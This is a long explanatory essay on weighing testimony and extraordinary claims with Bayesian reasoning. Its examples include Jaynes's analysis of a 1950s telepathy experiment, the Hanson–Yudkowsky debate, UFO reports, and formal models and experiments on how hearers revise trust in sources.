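A published experiment is testimony too, because readers see only the report. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed an example in chapter 5 of *Probability Theory* (2003). In 1954 the parapsychologists S. G. Soal and F. Bateman reported that a Mrs Gloria Stewart had made 37,100 attempts to identify cards by telepathy, with five possible answers each time. Guessing would give about 7,420 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 77. She was right 9,410 times, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that average.

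If Mrs Stewart was guessing, the probability of exactly this score is around 10^-139. If she had an ability that let her name 25.4% of the cards correctly, the probability is about 0.5%, which is about 10^136 times higher. If guessing and telepathy were the only possibilities, even a reader who began with a credence of 10^-100 in telepathy should have ended up practically certain of it.

Jaynes was not convinced, and he did not think he was being dogmatic. The calculation left out the hypotheses he considered most likely, which he grouped together as deception. For instance, somebody might have tricked the experimenters, or the experimenters might have altered their records. These hypotheses explain the score as well as telepathy does, and Jaynes thought each was more probable than telepathy to begin with.

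Suppose, for illustration, that telepathy has a prior of 10^-8, deception has a prior of 10^-2, and guessing has the remaining prior probability. Suppose also that the data are equally likely under telepathy and deception.

| How many times better telepathy or deception predicts the data than guessing does | Credence in telepathy | Credence in deception | Credence in guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data yet) | 0.00000001 | 1% | 99% |
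| 100 | 0.0000005 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.00000099 | 99% | 1% |
| 10^136 (Mrs Stewart's score) | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | almost zero |

The data raise the probability of telepathy a hundredfold, from 10^-8 to 10^-6. They multiply the probabilities of telepathy and deception by the same factor, so deception remains a million times more probable. Both gain probability only from the hypothesis that Mrs Stewart was merely guessing. Once the data have ruled that out, neither can rise further, and similar results on another million cards in the same laboratory would make no difference.

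Jaynes concluded that experiments like this one could never convince him of telepathy, and that sensational results are self-defeating. If deception has a higher prior than telepathy, the more strongly the data rule out guessing, the more strongly they support deception. He noted that Laplace had similarly observed that when people tell stories of miracles, the stories make it very probable that the tellers are mistaken or lying.

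The best way past this limit is to make a high score harder to get by cheating. If Mrs Stewart's critics had designed an experiment in which only one cheat in 1,000 could get such a score, and she had still got it, the final credence in telepathy would have been about one in 1,000. For the two hypotheses to be equally probable, the score would have had to be a million times less probable under deception than under telepathy.

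In a 1955 article in *Science*, the chemist George Price applied Hume's reasoning to telepathy research and argued that fraud was a better explanation of Soal's results. He had no direct proof, and in 1972 he published an apology to Soal. In 1978 Betty Markwick reported evidence that Soal had manipulated the data from earlier experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton. She found extra digits in the lists of targets, most of which matched a correct guess. This doesn't prove that the data on Mrs Stewart were false, but anyone who had assigned deception a probability of 1% should have raised it considerably.

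### Two readers of the same report

Jaynes also considered how the same information can drive people's opinions apart when they disagree about how trustworthy its source is. Suppose two open-minded readers of a telepathy report both give telepathy a prior of one in 1,000. Anna has seen a lot of bad research and thinks there is a 10% chance of deception. Ben knows the laboratory well and puts the chance of deception at one in 100,000. If the data rule out guessing and are equally likely under telepathy and deception, credence in telepathy rises from 0.1% to about 1% for Anna and about 99% for Ben.

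Their credences can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the scores never dip from one week to the next, and both readers think a faker would be 50 times as likely as a real telepath to produce such a smooth record. Anna's credence in telepathy falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, while Ben's rises from 0.1% to about 67%. They agree on the prior probability of telepathy and on how well each hypothesis predicts the report, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. Their credences differ only because Anna trusts the laboratory less.

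More reports of smooth scores from the same laboratory will not settle the matter. Anna and Ben disagree about whether there was deception, so they need evidence about that, such as an inspection of the original records.

### The Sagan proverb

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. In odds form, this means that an improbable claim needs a likelihood ratio greater than the odds against it to become more probable than not. But Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who had demanded "extraordinary proof" before Sagan's book, defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, and different people expect different things.

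Deming thinks this vagueness lets scientists dismiss anything outside the mainstream. His example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period. Critics called this an extraordinary claim, although sediments from the time contain glass and carbon spherules, high levels of iridium and signs of widespread fires. Sagan himself had warned that scientists' opposition to novelty was as big a problem as the public's gullibility.

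Deming prefers a definition he finds in Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a very large number of observations directly contradict it, and extraordinary evidence is an even larger number of observations in its favour. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations of hovering lead to establish that lead can hover. A claim to have produced heat by cold fusion, however, is not extraordinary unless many people have tried exactly the same experiment and failed.

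He is right that novelty alone does not make a claim improbable, but counting observations is a poor way to weigh them. You would expect to see a million falls whether lead never hovers or hovers once in a billion times. Those falls therefore do not outweigh a well-documented case of hovering, and the question is how probable it is that the documents are wrong. The demand for an exact match is also too strict. Nobody has tested the perpetual motion machine that an inventor will propose next year, but the prior that it works should be tiny, because energy conservation has held up in every other kind of experiment.

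Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* counts a claim as extraordinary if it violates a deep causal regularity or contains a lot of complicated detail without support. Alarming consequences or a lack of believers do not make a claim extraordinary. The entry also gives the example that if global temperatures failed to rise, you would explain this with some new fact, such as plants absorbing more carbon dioxide, before you concluded that you were wrong about infrared light. Expecting in advance that temperatures will not rise is therefore a more extraordinary claim than not expecting it.

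Some claims sound extraordinary but are probable given what you already know. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* uses the old claim that you are probably inhaling some of the molecules from Caesar's last breath. You can establish this with textbook facts and a little arithmetic, so it is surprising only if you haven't done the calculation.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2007, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about which claims the proverb fits. Hanson began by arguing that a claim is itself evidence. People rarely say that a friend's children have died in a strange accident unless they have good reason to think so, so hearers are right to believe them. An extraordinary claim is therefore often extraordinary evidence.

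One commenter gave an example from his own life. On 11 September 2001, half an hour before his PhD thesis defence, he read an email in Czech saying that two large planes had hit well-known buildings 50 miles away. The event was extremely improbable, but he believed it at once because the message seemed to come from the Czech Press Agency, and he could not imagine either the agency or the sender inventing such a thing.

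Yudkowsky accepted that claims are evidence but thought that they are sometimes too weak to justify belief. He imagined someone saying that their coffee is violating the conservation of angular momentum. Yudkowsky had never heard anyone tell this lie, so the false-report rate must be lower than it is for stories about dead relatives. But the prior probability that the claim is true is so much lower still that he wouldn't believe it.

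| Claim | Prior | True-report rate | False-report rate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My aunt died last week" | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 98% |
| "My coffee violates conservation of angular momentum" | 1 in 10^15 | 50% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 million |

The coffee claim is 10,000 times stronger evidence than the claim about the aunt, but its prior is a trillion times lower.

Hanson replied that the proverb fits mainly when the false-report rate is unusually high, as it is on topics where people too easily come to believe strange things, usually without consciously lying. Yudkowsky thought a different proverb covers such cases. When industry-funded studies reach the conclusions the industry wants, we say that he who pays the piper calls the tune.

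Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how people behave. Yudkowsky noted that a false-report rate too high for the prior is the same thing as a prior too low for the false-report rate. If false reports became rarer as fast as the events themselves, as they do in a lottery, a low prior would never be a reason for disbelief. Yudkowsky thought that they become rarer much more slowly, which is plausible for claims like the one about the coffee. There are always some people who are joking, confused or ill, and a well-established law of physics does not reduce their number. Hanson's account works better for the marriage rumours and for most gossip.

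In *Some Claims Are Just Too Extraordinary* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that he might believe the coffee story if *Physics Today* published it with at least three replications. Scientists designed replication to keep out false claims, so a replicated report has a much lower false-report rate than a remark in conversation. But he noted that some journals claim to publish replicated reports of extrasensory perception, and that even replication is sometimes not enough. Jaynes's calculation shows why. A replication helps only if it would have failed had the original result come from error or fraud.

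Yudkowsky's essay opens with a remark attributed to Thomas Jefferson, that he would sooner believe two Yankee professors had lied than that stones fell from the sky. Meteorites are real, so Hume's method led to the wrong answer here. A single report from two professors may have been too little evidence to establish the fact at the time. But Jefferson's prior rested on ignorance of what was in space, and readers who are very confident that something can't happen should consider whether their confidence rests on similar ignorance.

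### Hanson's model

Hanson's contribution to the dispute, *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, gives the calculation behind the two corrections that a hearer makes. He measures the size of a disaster on a logarithmic scale, which he calls magnitude. The probability of a disaster larger than x is proportional to x^-v, so a high v means that large disasters are very rare. The claimer receives a noisy signal s about the magnitude of the next disaster. The noise has variance d. (Hanson calls d a standard deviation, but his formulas are correct only if it is the variance.)

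A rational claimer knows that a high signal is more often a moderate disaster plus noise than a huge disaster, so his honest estimate is lower than the signal:

z = s − dv

He then announces an estimate z′, which may differ from z. He gets an attention reward of a × z′, so announcing a bigger disaster earns him more. He also gets a reward for truth, which depends on the probability he gave to what actually happens. Exaggeration reduces this second reward by (z′ − z)² / 2d on average, so he loses little by exaggerating slightly and much more by exaggerating a lot. His total reward is highest when z′ = z + ad.

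Finally, the claimer does not always choose the best option. The probability that he makes a particular claim is proportional to exp(r × payoff), where r measures how rational he is. His claims therefore scatter around z + ad with variance d/r. The hearer's best estimate of the magnitude is:

best estimate = z′ − ad − dv/r

The term ad corrects for exaggeration. The term dv/r corrects for the scatter, because moderate disasters are more common than huge ones, so a very high claim is more likely to be an overestimate of a moderate disaster. If the claimer is perfectly rational, the second term disappears because his estimate already allows for the rarity of huge disasters.

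Suppose that v = 1, d = 0.5, a = 2 and r = 1, using natural logarithms. The correction for exaggeration is then 1 and the correction for scatter is 0.5. Subtracting their total of 1.5 from the logarithm of a number divides the number by about 4.5. If the claimer says that the next disaster will kill a million people, the hearer's best estimate is about 223,000, and if he says 1,000 people, it is about 223. The divisor is the same because neither correction depends on z′. This illustrates Hanson's finding that the corrections and their relative sizes do not depend on how unlikely the claim is.

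For his argument to succeed under these formulas, Hanson would need to show that a × r is greater than v, which would make the correction for exaggeration larger than the correction for scatter. That is, he would need to show that claimers care enough about attention, and pursue it consistently enough, to outweigh the rarity of large disasters.

Readers of the Overcoming Bias post objected that the finding followed from how Hanson had set up the rewards. One proposed making attention increase with the square of the magnitude. With a payoff of this kind, the average claim becomes z ÷ (1 − 2ad), provided that 2ad is less than 1, so exaggeration grows with the size of the claim. If d is 0.5 and a is 0.2, a claimer who honestly expects 1,000 deaths will typically announce about 5,600, and one who expects a million will announce about 32 million. The hearer should then divide the larger claim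 by much more than the smaller one.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, objected that attention stops growing once a claim is large enough, because a researcher who announces that the greenhouse effect will destroy the galaxy only makes people laugh. He thought claims might fall into two groups, one near the honest estimate and the other near whatever size of claim attracts the most attention. He also doubted that the mathematics captured what people mean by an extraordinary claim, since they use the term for a claim that breaks a rule such as "we've never had a flood that large" and don't have a probability distribution for floods in mind. Hanson accepted that other models might give different results. Another commenter asked what would happen if claimers expected the discount and inflated their claims to compensate, which the model does not address.

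### UFO reports

Sixteen years later, Hanson defended an extraordinary claim of his own in a 2023 post called "My awkward inference". He wrote that people had reported more than 100,000 UFO sightings since 1940, and that about 5% of these were hard to explain because of the number or quality of the witnesses or the physical evidence. He guessed that in at least 1,000 of these hard cases, the objects also seemed to have abilities far beyond any known technology. He listed four possible explanations: mistakes and hallucinations, lies and hoaxes, amazing devices belonging to secret groups on Earth, and amazing devices from beyond Earth. He felt forced to put substantial weight on the last two for at least some of the sightings.

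The philosopher David Thorstad criticised this reasoning in *Epistemics* (2023), a post in a series about standards of evidence. He agreed with Hanson that scattered hoaxers could not account for most of the reports, and that a conspiracy large enough to do so was implausible, since sightings also came from countries like the Soviet Union. But Hanson's only argument against mistakes as an explanation was that most of them would have to be close to gross incompetence, and that anyone who could not see this should pay more attention. Thorstad also asked why the same reasoning would not support ghosts, witches and Bigfoot. Hanson had said only that the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies looked much worse to him.

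On Hanson's figures, about one report in 100 is both strong and dramatic. Such reports support exotic explanations only if honest mistakes and hoaxes would produce them at a lower rate, and Hanson does not estimate that rate. These 1,000 reports were also selected from 100,000 sightings for being hard to explain, so they would look impressive even if every sighting had an ordinary cause.

Even 1,000 strong reports may not include a real case. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being real, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. But the chances are not independent, because they all depend on whether devices of this kind exist and on how often observers make spectacular mistakes. As in Mrs Stewart's experiment, more reports of the same type rule out rare coincidences but don't help distinguish between the remaining explanations.

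It is odd that the proverb was used against Hanson here, because he had said it belongs to topics where people too easily believe strange things, and UFO sightings are a good example. Thorstad justified the proverb as Yudkowsky had in 2007, arguing that extraordinary claims are unlikely in themselves, so weaker evidence can't make them probable. In the same post, he criticised Yudkowsky for saying confidently that the Bank of Japan's policies had cost the country trillions of dollars.

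Yudkowsky also rejected Hanson's theory about UFOs, but his objection concerned the true-report rate. To explain why aliens would be visible only occasionally and never clearly, Hanson had suggested that they stay mysterious to maximise their status. Yudkowsky did not believe that alien psychology would work this way. If he is right, we should not expect blurry sightings even if aliens are nearby, so the sightings are weaker evidence for them. *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* answers that aliens might want to stay hidden from other civilisations, or to study ours, and that neither motive requires them to hide from us completely. These motives would make the sightings less surprising if aliens are nearby, but every extra assumption about what the aliens want also lowers the prior of the whole hypothesis.

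Two articles in *Skeptic* used the proverb on opposite sides of a later debate over American officials' claims that the government knows of non-human visitors. *What Would Falsify "There's Nothing There"?* argues that the sceptics' explanation is extraordinary too, because several people with security clearances would have to risk prosecution for perjury, and the bodies that oversee the intelligence agencies would have to miss the signs of disinformation. *What Would Falsify Belief in Aliens?* replies that the biggest discovery in human history can't rest on eyewitnesses and grainy videos.

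Deception needs a prior like any other hypothesis, and a large conspiracy should have a low one. But the argument from perjury applies only to people who lie under oath. An official who sincerely repeats what a mistaken colleague told him does not commit perjury, so the threat of prosecution does little to lower the chance that he would make the same report if there were no visitors.

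## An acquaintance asserts something you disbelieve

Suppose a distant acquaintance writes on social media that childhood vaccines cause autism, and you are fairly sure they don't. If you trusted him at all, his post should make you slightly less sure. It should also make you trust him less, because a reliable person would probably not have written it. You have to revise both opinions at once, and how far you revise each depends on the other.

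Judging an acquaintance's claim would be easier if you knew his record. You can work out how reliable a pregnancy test is by comparing its results with who turns out to be pregnant. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this an outcome-based strategy. In a belief-based strategy, you judge a source by how well its claims fit what you already believe. If someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you trust him less without checking. Most people who read about vaccines on social media can use only the belief-based strategy.

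### A source that either knows or guesses

The simplest model of belief-based trust comes from *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, who designed it for scientific instruments. They assume that a source is one of two kinds, and you don't know which. A reliable source asserts H if H is true and denies H if H is false. An unreliable source is a randomiser, which asserts H with probability a whether or not H is true.

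Let h be your prior credence in H, and let r be your trust, meaning your credence that the source is reliable. The model assumes that h and r are independent, so finding out that your acquaintance was reliable would not change your mind about vaccines until he said something about them. If H is true, he will assert it if he is reliable, and also if he is a randomiser who happens to say yes. If H is false, only a randomiser will assert it. The two rates are therefore:

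true-report rate = r + (1 − r)a

false-report rate = (1 − r)a

Bayes' rule then gives your new credence in the claim and your new trust in the source:

P(H | E) = h[r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a]

P(reliable | E) = hr ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a]

The denominator is the same in both because it is the total probability of hearing the claim.

Let h be 5%, which is far more than the evidence on vaccines warrants but keeps the arithmetic simple, and let r and a both be 50%. The true-report rate is then 75% and the false-report rate is 25%, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Your credence in the claim rises from 5% to about 14%, and your trust falls from 50% to about 9%.

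If the source is reliable, the claim is certainly true, and if he is a randomiser, you are back at your prior of 5%. Weighting these two cases by your revised trust in him gives a new credence of 9% × 1 + 91% × 5%, or about 14%. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a similar formula for an agent who only partly trusts the description of an experiment. That agent also revises the trust after seeing the result and then averages over the possibilities.

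The randomiser's habits matter a great deal. The table keeps h at 5% and r at 50%.

| If he is a randomiser, he makes the claim… | Likelihood ratio | New credence in the claim | New trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 11 | 37% | 33% |
| 50% of the time | 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 90% of the time | 2.1 | 10% | 5% |

A post from someone who shares every health scare he comes across is weak evidence for the scare and strong evidence that he is a randomiser. Your trust in a speaker falls whenever h is smaller than a, that is, when you think the claim is less likely to be true than a randomiser is to make it. McGrew's test for witnesses has the same form.

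The assumption that everyone states a view looks unrealistic for social media, where most people never mention vaccines. But their silence doesn't change the likelihood ratio if both kinds of source are equally quiet, just as it didn't for the taciturn neighbour.

### Why the claim can't lower your credence

Dividing the true-report rate by the false-report rate gives

likelihood ratio = 1 + r ÷ [(1 − r)a]

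This is greater than 1 whenever r is greater than zero. However little you trust your acquaintance, his post can't make you more confident that vaccines are safe. At worst, you become certain that he is a randomiser and ignore him. The model has no anti-reliable sources, so it can't describe the neighbour who warns people about jellyfish mainly on days when there are none.

Bovens and Hartmann found an exception when a source reports on signs of H instead of on H itself. Suppose you are 50% sure that a factory is polluting the river. Pollution would make dead fish 40% likely and a strange smell 40% likely, and each has a 10% chance without pollution. Your acquaintance has a 30% chance of being reliable, and if he is a randomiser, he reports bad news 90% of the time. When he tells you about dead fish, your credence in pollution rises to 53.2%. When he then tells you about the smell, it drops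 to 51.9%, although both reports point towards pollution. The second report makes you more suspicious that he always has something alarming to say, and this undermines the first one too. The effect is small here, and it needs a source you hardly trust, who readily says yes, reporting on weak signs. (Bovens and Hartmann also found odd results with several witnesses.)

In this model, a reliable source never makes a mistake. If your acquaintance later posts that vaccines don't cause autism, he has contradicted himself and can't be reliable, so your trust in him falls to zero and your credence that vaccines cause autism returns to 5%. Real people change their minds and sometimes get things wrong, so the model fits best when you know almost nothing about a source and have heard only one or two claims from it.

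### Expertise and trustworthiness

A source can be unreliable for two reasons. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) distinguishes expertise, the capacity to give accurate information on a subject, from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. A carpenter knows about wood but not neurosurgery. If she has surplus wood to sell, she may recommend it for a job she knows it doesn't suit.

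A small calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a source knows the answer to a yes-or-no question with probability k and otherwise guesses, with an equal chance of being right or wrong. When he knows the answer, he says the opposite with probability d. The probability that his report is true is then

x = 1/2 + k(1/2 − d)

Expertise, k, determines how far x is from one half, and trustworthiness determines the direction. If the carpenter knows the answer 90% of the time and lies about it 70% of the time, her reports are true only 32% of the time, and you should lean towards the opposite of what she tells you. An equally dishonest person who knows the answer only 10% of the time is right 48% of the time, which is close to chance.

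An anti-reliable source therefore needs access to the truth. Your acquaintance probably believes what he wrote about vaccines and has no special knowledge of them, so even if he is completely wrong, you have little reason to treat his next claim as evidence for its opposite. He could still be anti-reliable if he copies his claims from someone who knows the facts and spreads falsehoods on purpose.

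### Olsson's model

The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model that allows for anti-reliable sources. It gives each source a reliability x from 0 to 1, rather than sorting sources into two kinds. Reliability is the probability that the source's report is true, so a source with x = 1 is always right, one with x = 0.5 is a randomiser, and one with x = 0 is always wrong. Your trust in a source is a probability distribution τ(x) over these values, with mean m.

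When the source asserts H, the true-report rate is m and the false-report rate is 1 − m. You update your credence by

posterior odds = prior odds × m ÷ (1 − m)

and your trust by

new τ(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] ÷ [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

The second equation gives more weight to values of x that would have made this claim likely, which are the low values if you think H is probably false.

In this model, a claim raises your credence if m, the rate at which you expect the speaker to be right, is above one half, and lowers it if m is below. Suppose you expect a used-car dealer to be right only 30% of the time when he praises a car. If you were 50% sure that a car was good, his praise lowers your credence to 30%.

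von Sydow and colleagues usually start their agents with a distribution that favours high reliability, in which τ(x) is 2x and m is two-thirds. With this starting point and a prior of 5%, your acquaintance's post raises your credence in the vaccine claim to 9.5% and lowers his mean reliability from 67% to 52%. He is now almost a randomiser in your eyes. If he makes another claim that you consider 5% likely, on an unrelated subject, his mean reliability falls to 42%. He then tells you that the café on your street has closed down, which you thought had a 50% chance of being true. Your credence drops to 42%, so he has convinced you, slightly, that the café is open.

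### When the prior decides which way the evidence points

Now suppose that your cousin reads the same three posts. She starts with the same trust in the acquaintance and the same credence that the café has closed as you did, but she was already 95% sure of the first two claims. His mean reliability therefore rises to 79% for her, and his last post raises her credence that the café has closed to 79% as well, whereas it lowered yours.

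Critics find it troubling that, in this model, a person's prior determines whether a report counts as evidence for a claim or against it, because we normally expect evidence to correct our priors. Someone who starts out wrong about vaccines will come to trust people who share the mistake and treat honest doctors' statements as evidence for the opposite.

Neither you nor your cousin has broken any rule of probability. Nor did Jaynes's diverging readers, but they disagreed from the start about how honest the laboratory was, whereas you and your cousin had the same trust in the source. The result looks absurd in the café case because opinions about vaccines have very little to do with knowing whether a café is open. The model uses one reliability for everything a source says, so keeping a separate estimate for each subject would remove part of the problem. The problem would remain when all the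 posts were about medicine.

Applying the equations one report at a time creates a second problem. Suppose your acquaintance posts the vaccine claim four times, looking into the matter afresh before each post. The middle columns of the table below show the results of applying Olsson's equations after each post, with the latest credence and trust as the new starting point. The last column shows the result of considering all the posts together.

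| Posts so far | Credence, one post at a time | Mean reliability, one post at a time | Credence, all posts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 67% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 52% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 43% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 37% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 31% | 20.8% |

If you update on one post at a time, the third and fourth posts lower your credence, and you end up slightly below where you started. If you update on all the posts together, each one raises your credence. The second method, shown in the last column, is correct because your opinions about the claim and about the source are no longer independent after the first post. If the claim is true, he has just been right, and his expected reliability is 75%. If it is false, he has just been wrong, and his expected reliability is 50%. The second post therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.5, or 1.5. The step-by-step method uses the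 average of 52% in both cases and gets 1.1.

The step-by-step method can also give different results when the same reports arrive in a different order. Von Sydow and colleagues accept that the method is a naive kind of Bayesian reasoning, but they consider it a possible rule of thumb. Nobody can remember every past claim and redo the calculation whenever a new one arrives.

The full calculation has its own weakness, since it depends heavily on the trust you began with. If you had started with a mean reliability of one-third instead of two-thirds, using the mirror image of the same distribution, the four posts would have lowered your credence from 5% to 1% instead of raising it to 21%. More posts would only push you further in the same direction, because you never find out whether any of them was true.

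### Simulations of trust

Belief-based trust might still work well enough on average. von Sydow and colleagues describe simulations that tested this. An agent started with a credence of 50% in a claim and a mean trust of about two-thirds. It then received ten reports from one source whose actual reliability was fixed somewhere between 0 and 1. The researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and measured how far the final credence was from the truth. They compared agents that updated their trust with agents that kept it at 66%, and with an ideal agent that knew the source's actual reliability.

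The ordinary agent that updated its trust in the source performed much like the one that didn't, and did slightly worse when the source was better than chance. Both did badly with anti-reliable sources, although Olsson's model can represent such sources.

If you update your trust in a source along with your credence in his claims, you can come to trust a liar more. Suppose H is true, and a source who always lies denies it twice. You start with 50% credence in H and 67% trust in him. The first denial lowers your credence to 33% but leaves your trust unchanged, because you had no opinion about H to check it against. You now lean towards thinking H is false, so the second denial raises your trust to 70%. It also lowers your credence to 20%. More denials would raise your trust further. Starting with a neutral trust of 50% doesn't help, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 and you learn nothing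 from him about H.

Agents did better if they knew how often claims of this kind are true and used that rate as their prior. Their trust in the source became more accurate, but their errors about the claim remained large in many of the settings. The same three researchers later ran the same tests on a step-by-step version of the Bovens–Hartmann model. When agents didn't know the rate, this model was almost exactly as accurate as Olsson's. The researchers concluded that neither model can bootstrap trust, meaning that neither can accurately estimate a source's reliability without a record of how its earlier claims turned out.

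Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents who each received their own evidence about a true claim and sometimes told their neighbours what they believed once they were at least 80% sure. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents who updated their trust in their neighbours approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the trust-updating agents split permanently into two camps. Each camp treated the other's reports as evidence for the opposite, so disagreement made agents more confident when it should have made them less so. Because the simulated agents have no feelings or loyalties, the updating rule alone caused the split.

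### Do people judge sources this way?

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn, Olsson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people revise their trust in a speaker according to how expected the speaker's claim is. In one pair of experiments, participants read short scenarios in which a speaker made either an expected claim ("one of the best remedies against a severe cough is lots to drink") or an unexpected one (the same sentence with valium as the remedy). The speaker was either reliable, such as a clinical nurse specialist, or unreliable, such as a drug addict. A conference version of the paper (Collins and colleagues, 2015) also lists an oven salesperson on commission and a five-year-old with a toy weather station as unreliable speakers.

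Some participants rated how convincing the claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Others rated the speaker's reliability before and after learning what he had claimed. The researchers then repeated both experiments with new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The brackets in the table show the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true average change, according to their Bayesian analysis.

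| What participants rated | Sample | Condition | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 99, mostly from Lund University | Reliable speaker | +1.84 (1.37 to 2.30) |
| | | Unreliable speaker | −0.72 (−1.15 to −0.29) |
| The claim | 79 online workers | Reliable speaker | +2.23 (1.76 to 2.70) |
| | | Unreliable speaker | −1.73 (−2.28 to −1.18) |
| The speaker | 131, mostly from Lund University | Expected claim | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) |
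| | | Unexpected claim | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) |
| The speaker | 79 online workers | Expected claim | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) |
| | | Unexpected claim | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) |

Participants clearly trusted speakers more after an expected claim. An unexpected claim lowered trust in the Lund sample, but the result for the online workers was inconclusive, possibly because they found the "unexpected" claims less surprising. In the claim-rating experiments, the online workers rated these claims 4.31 on average before learning who the speaker was, compared with 2.96 in the Lund sample.

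Participants found claims less convincing after learning that an unreliable person had made them. Collins and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, which Olsson's model allows and the Bovens–Hartmann model does not. But someone who reads a bare claim in a survey may assume that an ordinary, fairly reliable person made it, so the first rating may already include some trust in that imagined speaker. Learning that the speaker is a drug addict would then remove that trust and return the rating to what it would have been without any testimony. Learning that a randomiser produced the claim would have the same effect. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have needed a rating of how likely the fact was before anyone had asserted it.

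A final experiment, with 416 online workers, did not mention reliability. Participants read that a speaker had made an expected or an unexpected claim and later made another on a different matter. The nurse, for example, first recommended either valium or drinks for a cough and then said that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. Participants rated only the later claim, and found it 0.64 points more convincing (0.24 to 1.05) if the speaker's first claim had been expected. A third group saw only the later claim. Their ratings fell in between, but did not differ clearly from those of either other group. People seem to carry trust over from one claim to the next without prompting, but the experiment does not show whether they ever come to believe the opposite of what a speaker tells them.

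Madsen and colleagues found that participants trusted a source less after he reported something improbable, but trusted him more again once other sources confirmed it.

### Where the first trust comes from

The result of every calculation so far has depended on the hearer's initial trust in the source. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to that trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the disagreement to Hume and the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, and credits C. A. J. Coady with naming the two sides in 1973.

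Reductionists share Hume's view that you are justified in believing testimony only because of other evidence, above all experience. Anti-reductionists, following Reid, think testimony is a basic source of justification, like perception or memory, and that you may trust a speaker unless you have a reason not to. Reid pointed out that children trust people the most, although they have the least experience. If trust came from experience, it would grow as children get older, but they become more cautious instead.

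The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the anti-reductionist default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may properly accept what a speaker asserts unless the hearer has a special reason to object. If a stranger tells you to turn right for the petrol station, you turn right. Hearers usually can't check a speaker's honesty or competence, yet they have to rely on testimony for most of what they know. A weaker version of the rule holds only that an assertion gives the hearer some reason to believe it.

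Elizabeth Fricker objects that a rule of this kind makes hearers gullible, and argues that they have a duty to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that an anti-reductionist can also require hearers to be alert to such signs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may be largely about labels. Few philosophers now defend Hume's position in full, since it would require a hearer to have enough experience to infer that each speaker is reliable.

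In the models, the two positions are different rules for setting r or m before the source has said anything. An anti-reductionist starts with a high value. In the Bovens–Hartmann model with a = 50%, a trust of 90% raises a claim you thought 50% likely, such as the stranger's directions, to 95%, which is close to the plain acceptance that the default rule describes. The same trust raises the vaccine claim from 5% to 50%, while your trust in the acquaintance drops from 90% to 47%. Half-believing a medical falsehood because of one post seems far too credulous, but that result is mostly due to the illustrative 5% prior. With a prior of one in 10,000, the same trust leaves you with a credence of about 0.2%. The anti-reductionist can add that the default rule covers easily known matters on which the speaker has little motive to deceive, and that having good reasons to disbelieve a claim is a special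 reason to object.

A reductionist sets the prior on trust from evidence, such as how often people like this acquaintance have been right about matters like this one. If you have no such evidence, m should stay near one half in Olsson's model, so the acquaintance's post should hardly affect your credence. This protects you from liars, but it also prevents you from learning much from a stranger, even one who is nearly always right.

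The simulations give some support to both sides. An agent with no initial trust learned nothing from the reports, much as Reid would have expected. An agent with initial trust but no knowledge of outcomes could not find out that it had trusted the wrong source, much as Hume would have expected. A reductionist can answer that ordinary hearers do know many outcomes, such as when they have followed a stranger's directions and found the petrol station. This seems right for directions, but nobody can learn from personal experience whether vaccines cause autism, because one child's history can't show it. For questions like this, the hearer has to rely on a record of reliability from some other group of claims.

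It is often unclear which group to use. In a recent argument for "testimonial underdetermination", Sarah is 80% sure that her colleague Mark is good at his job. Another colleague, who has just lost an award to Mark, tells her that his work is sloppy. If Sarah goes by the colleague's past honesty, she might put the colleague's reliability at 80%, and her credence that Mark is good falls to 50%. If she treats the colleague as a disappointed rival, she might put it at 30%, and her credence rises to 90%. According to the argument, Sarah's evidence doesn't favour either way of judging the colleague, so she may rationally adopt either one, and practical matters such as the value of a friendship may guide her choice.

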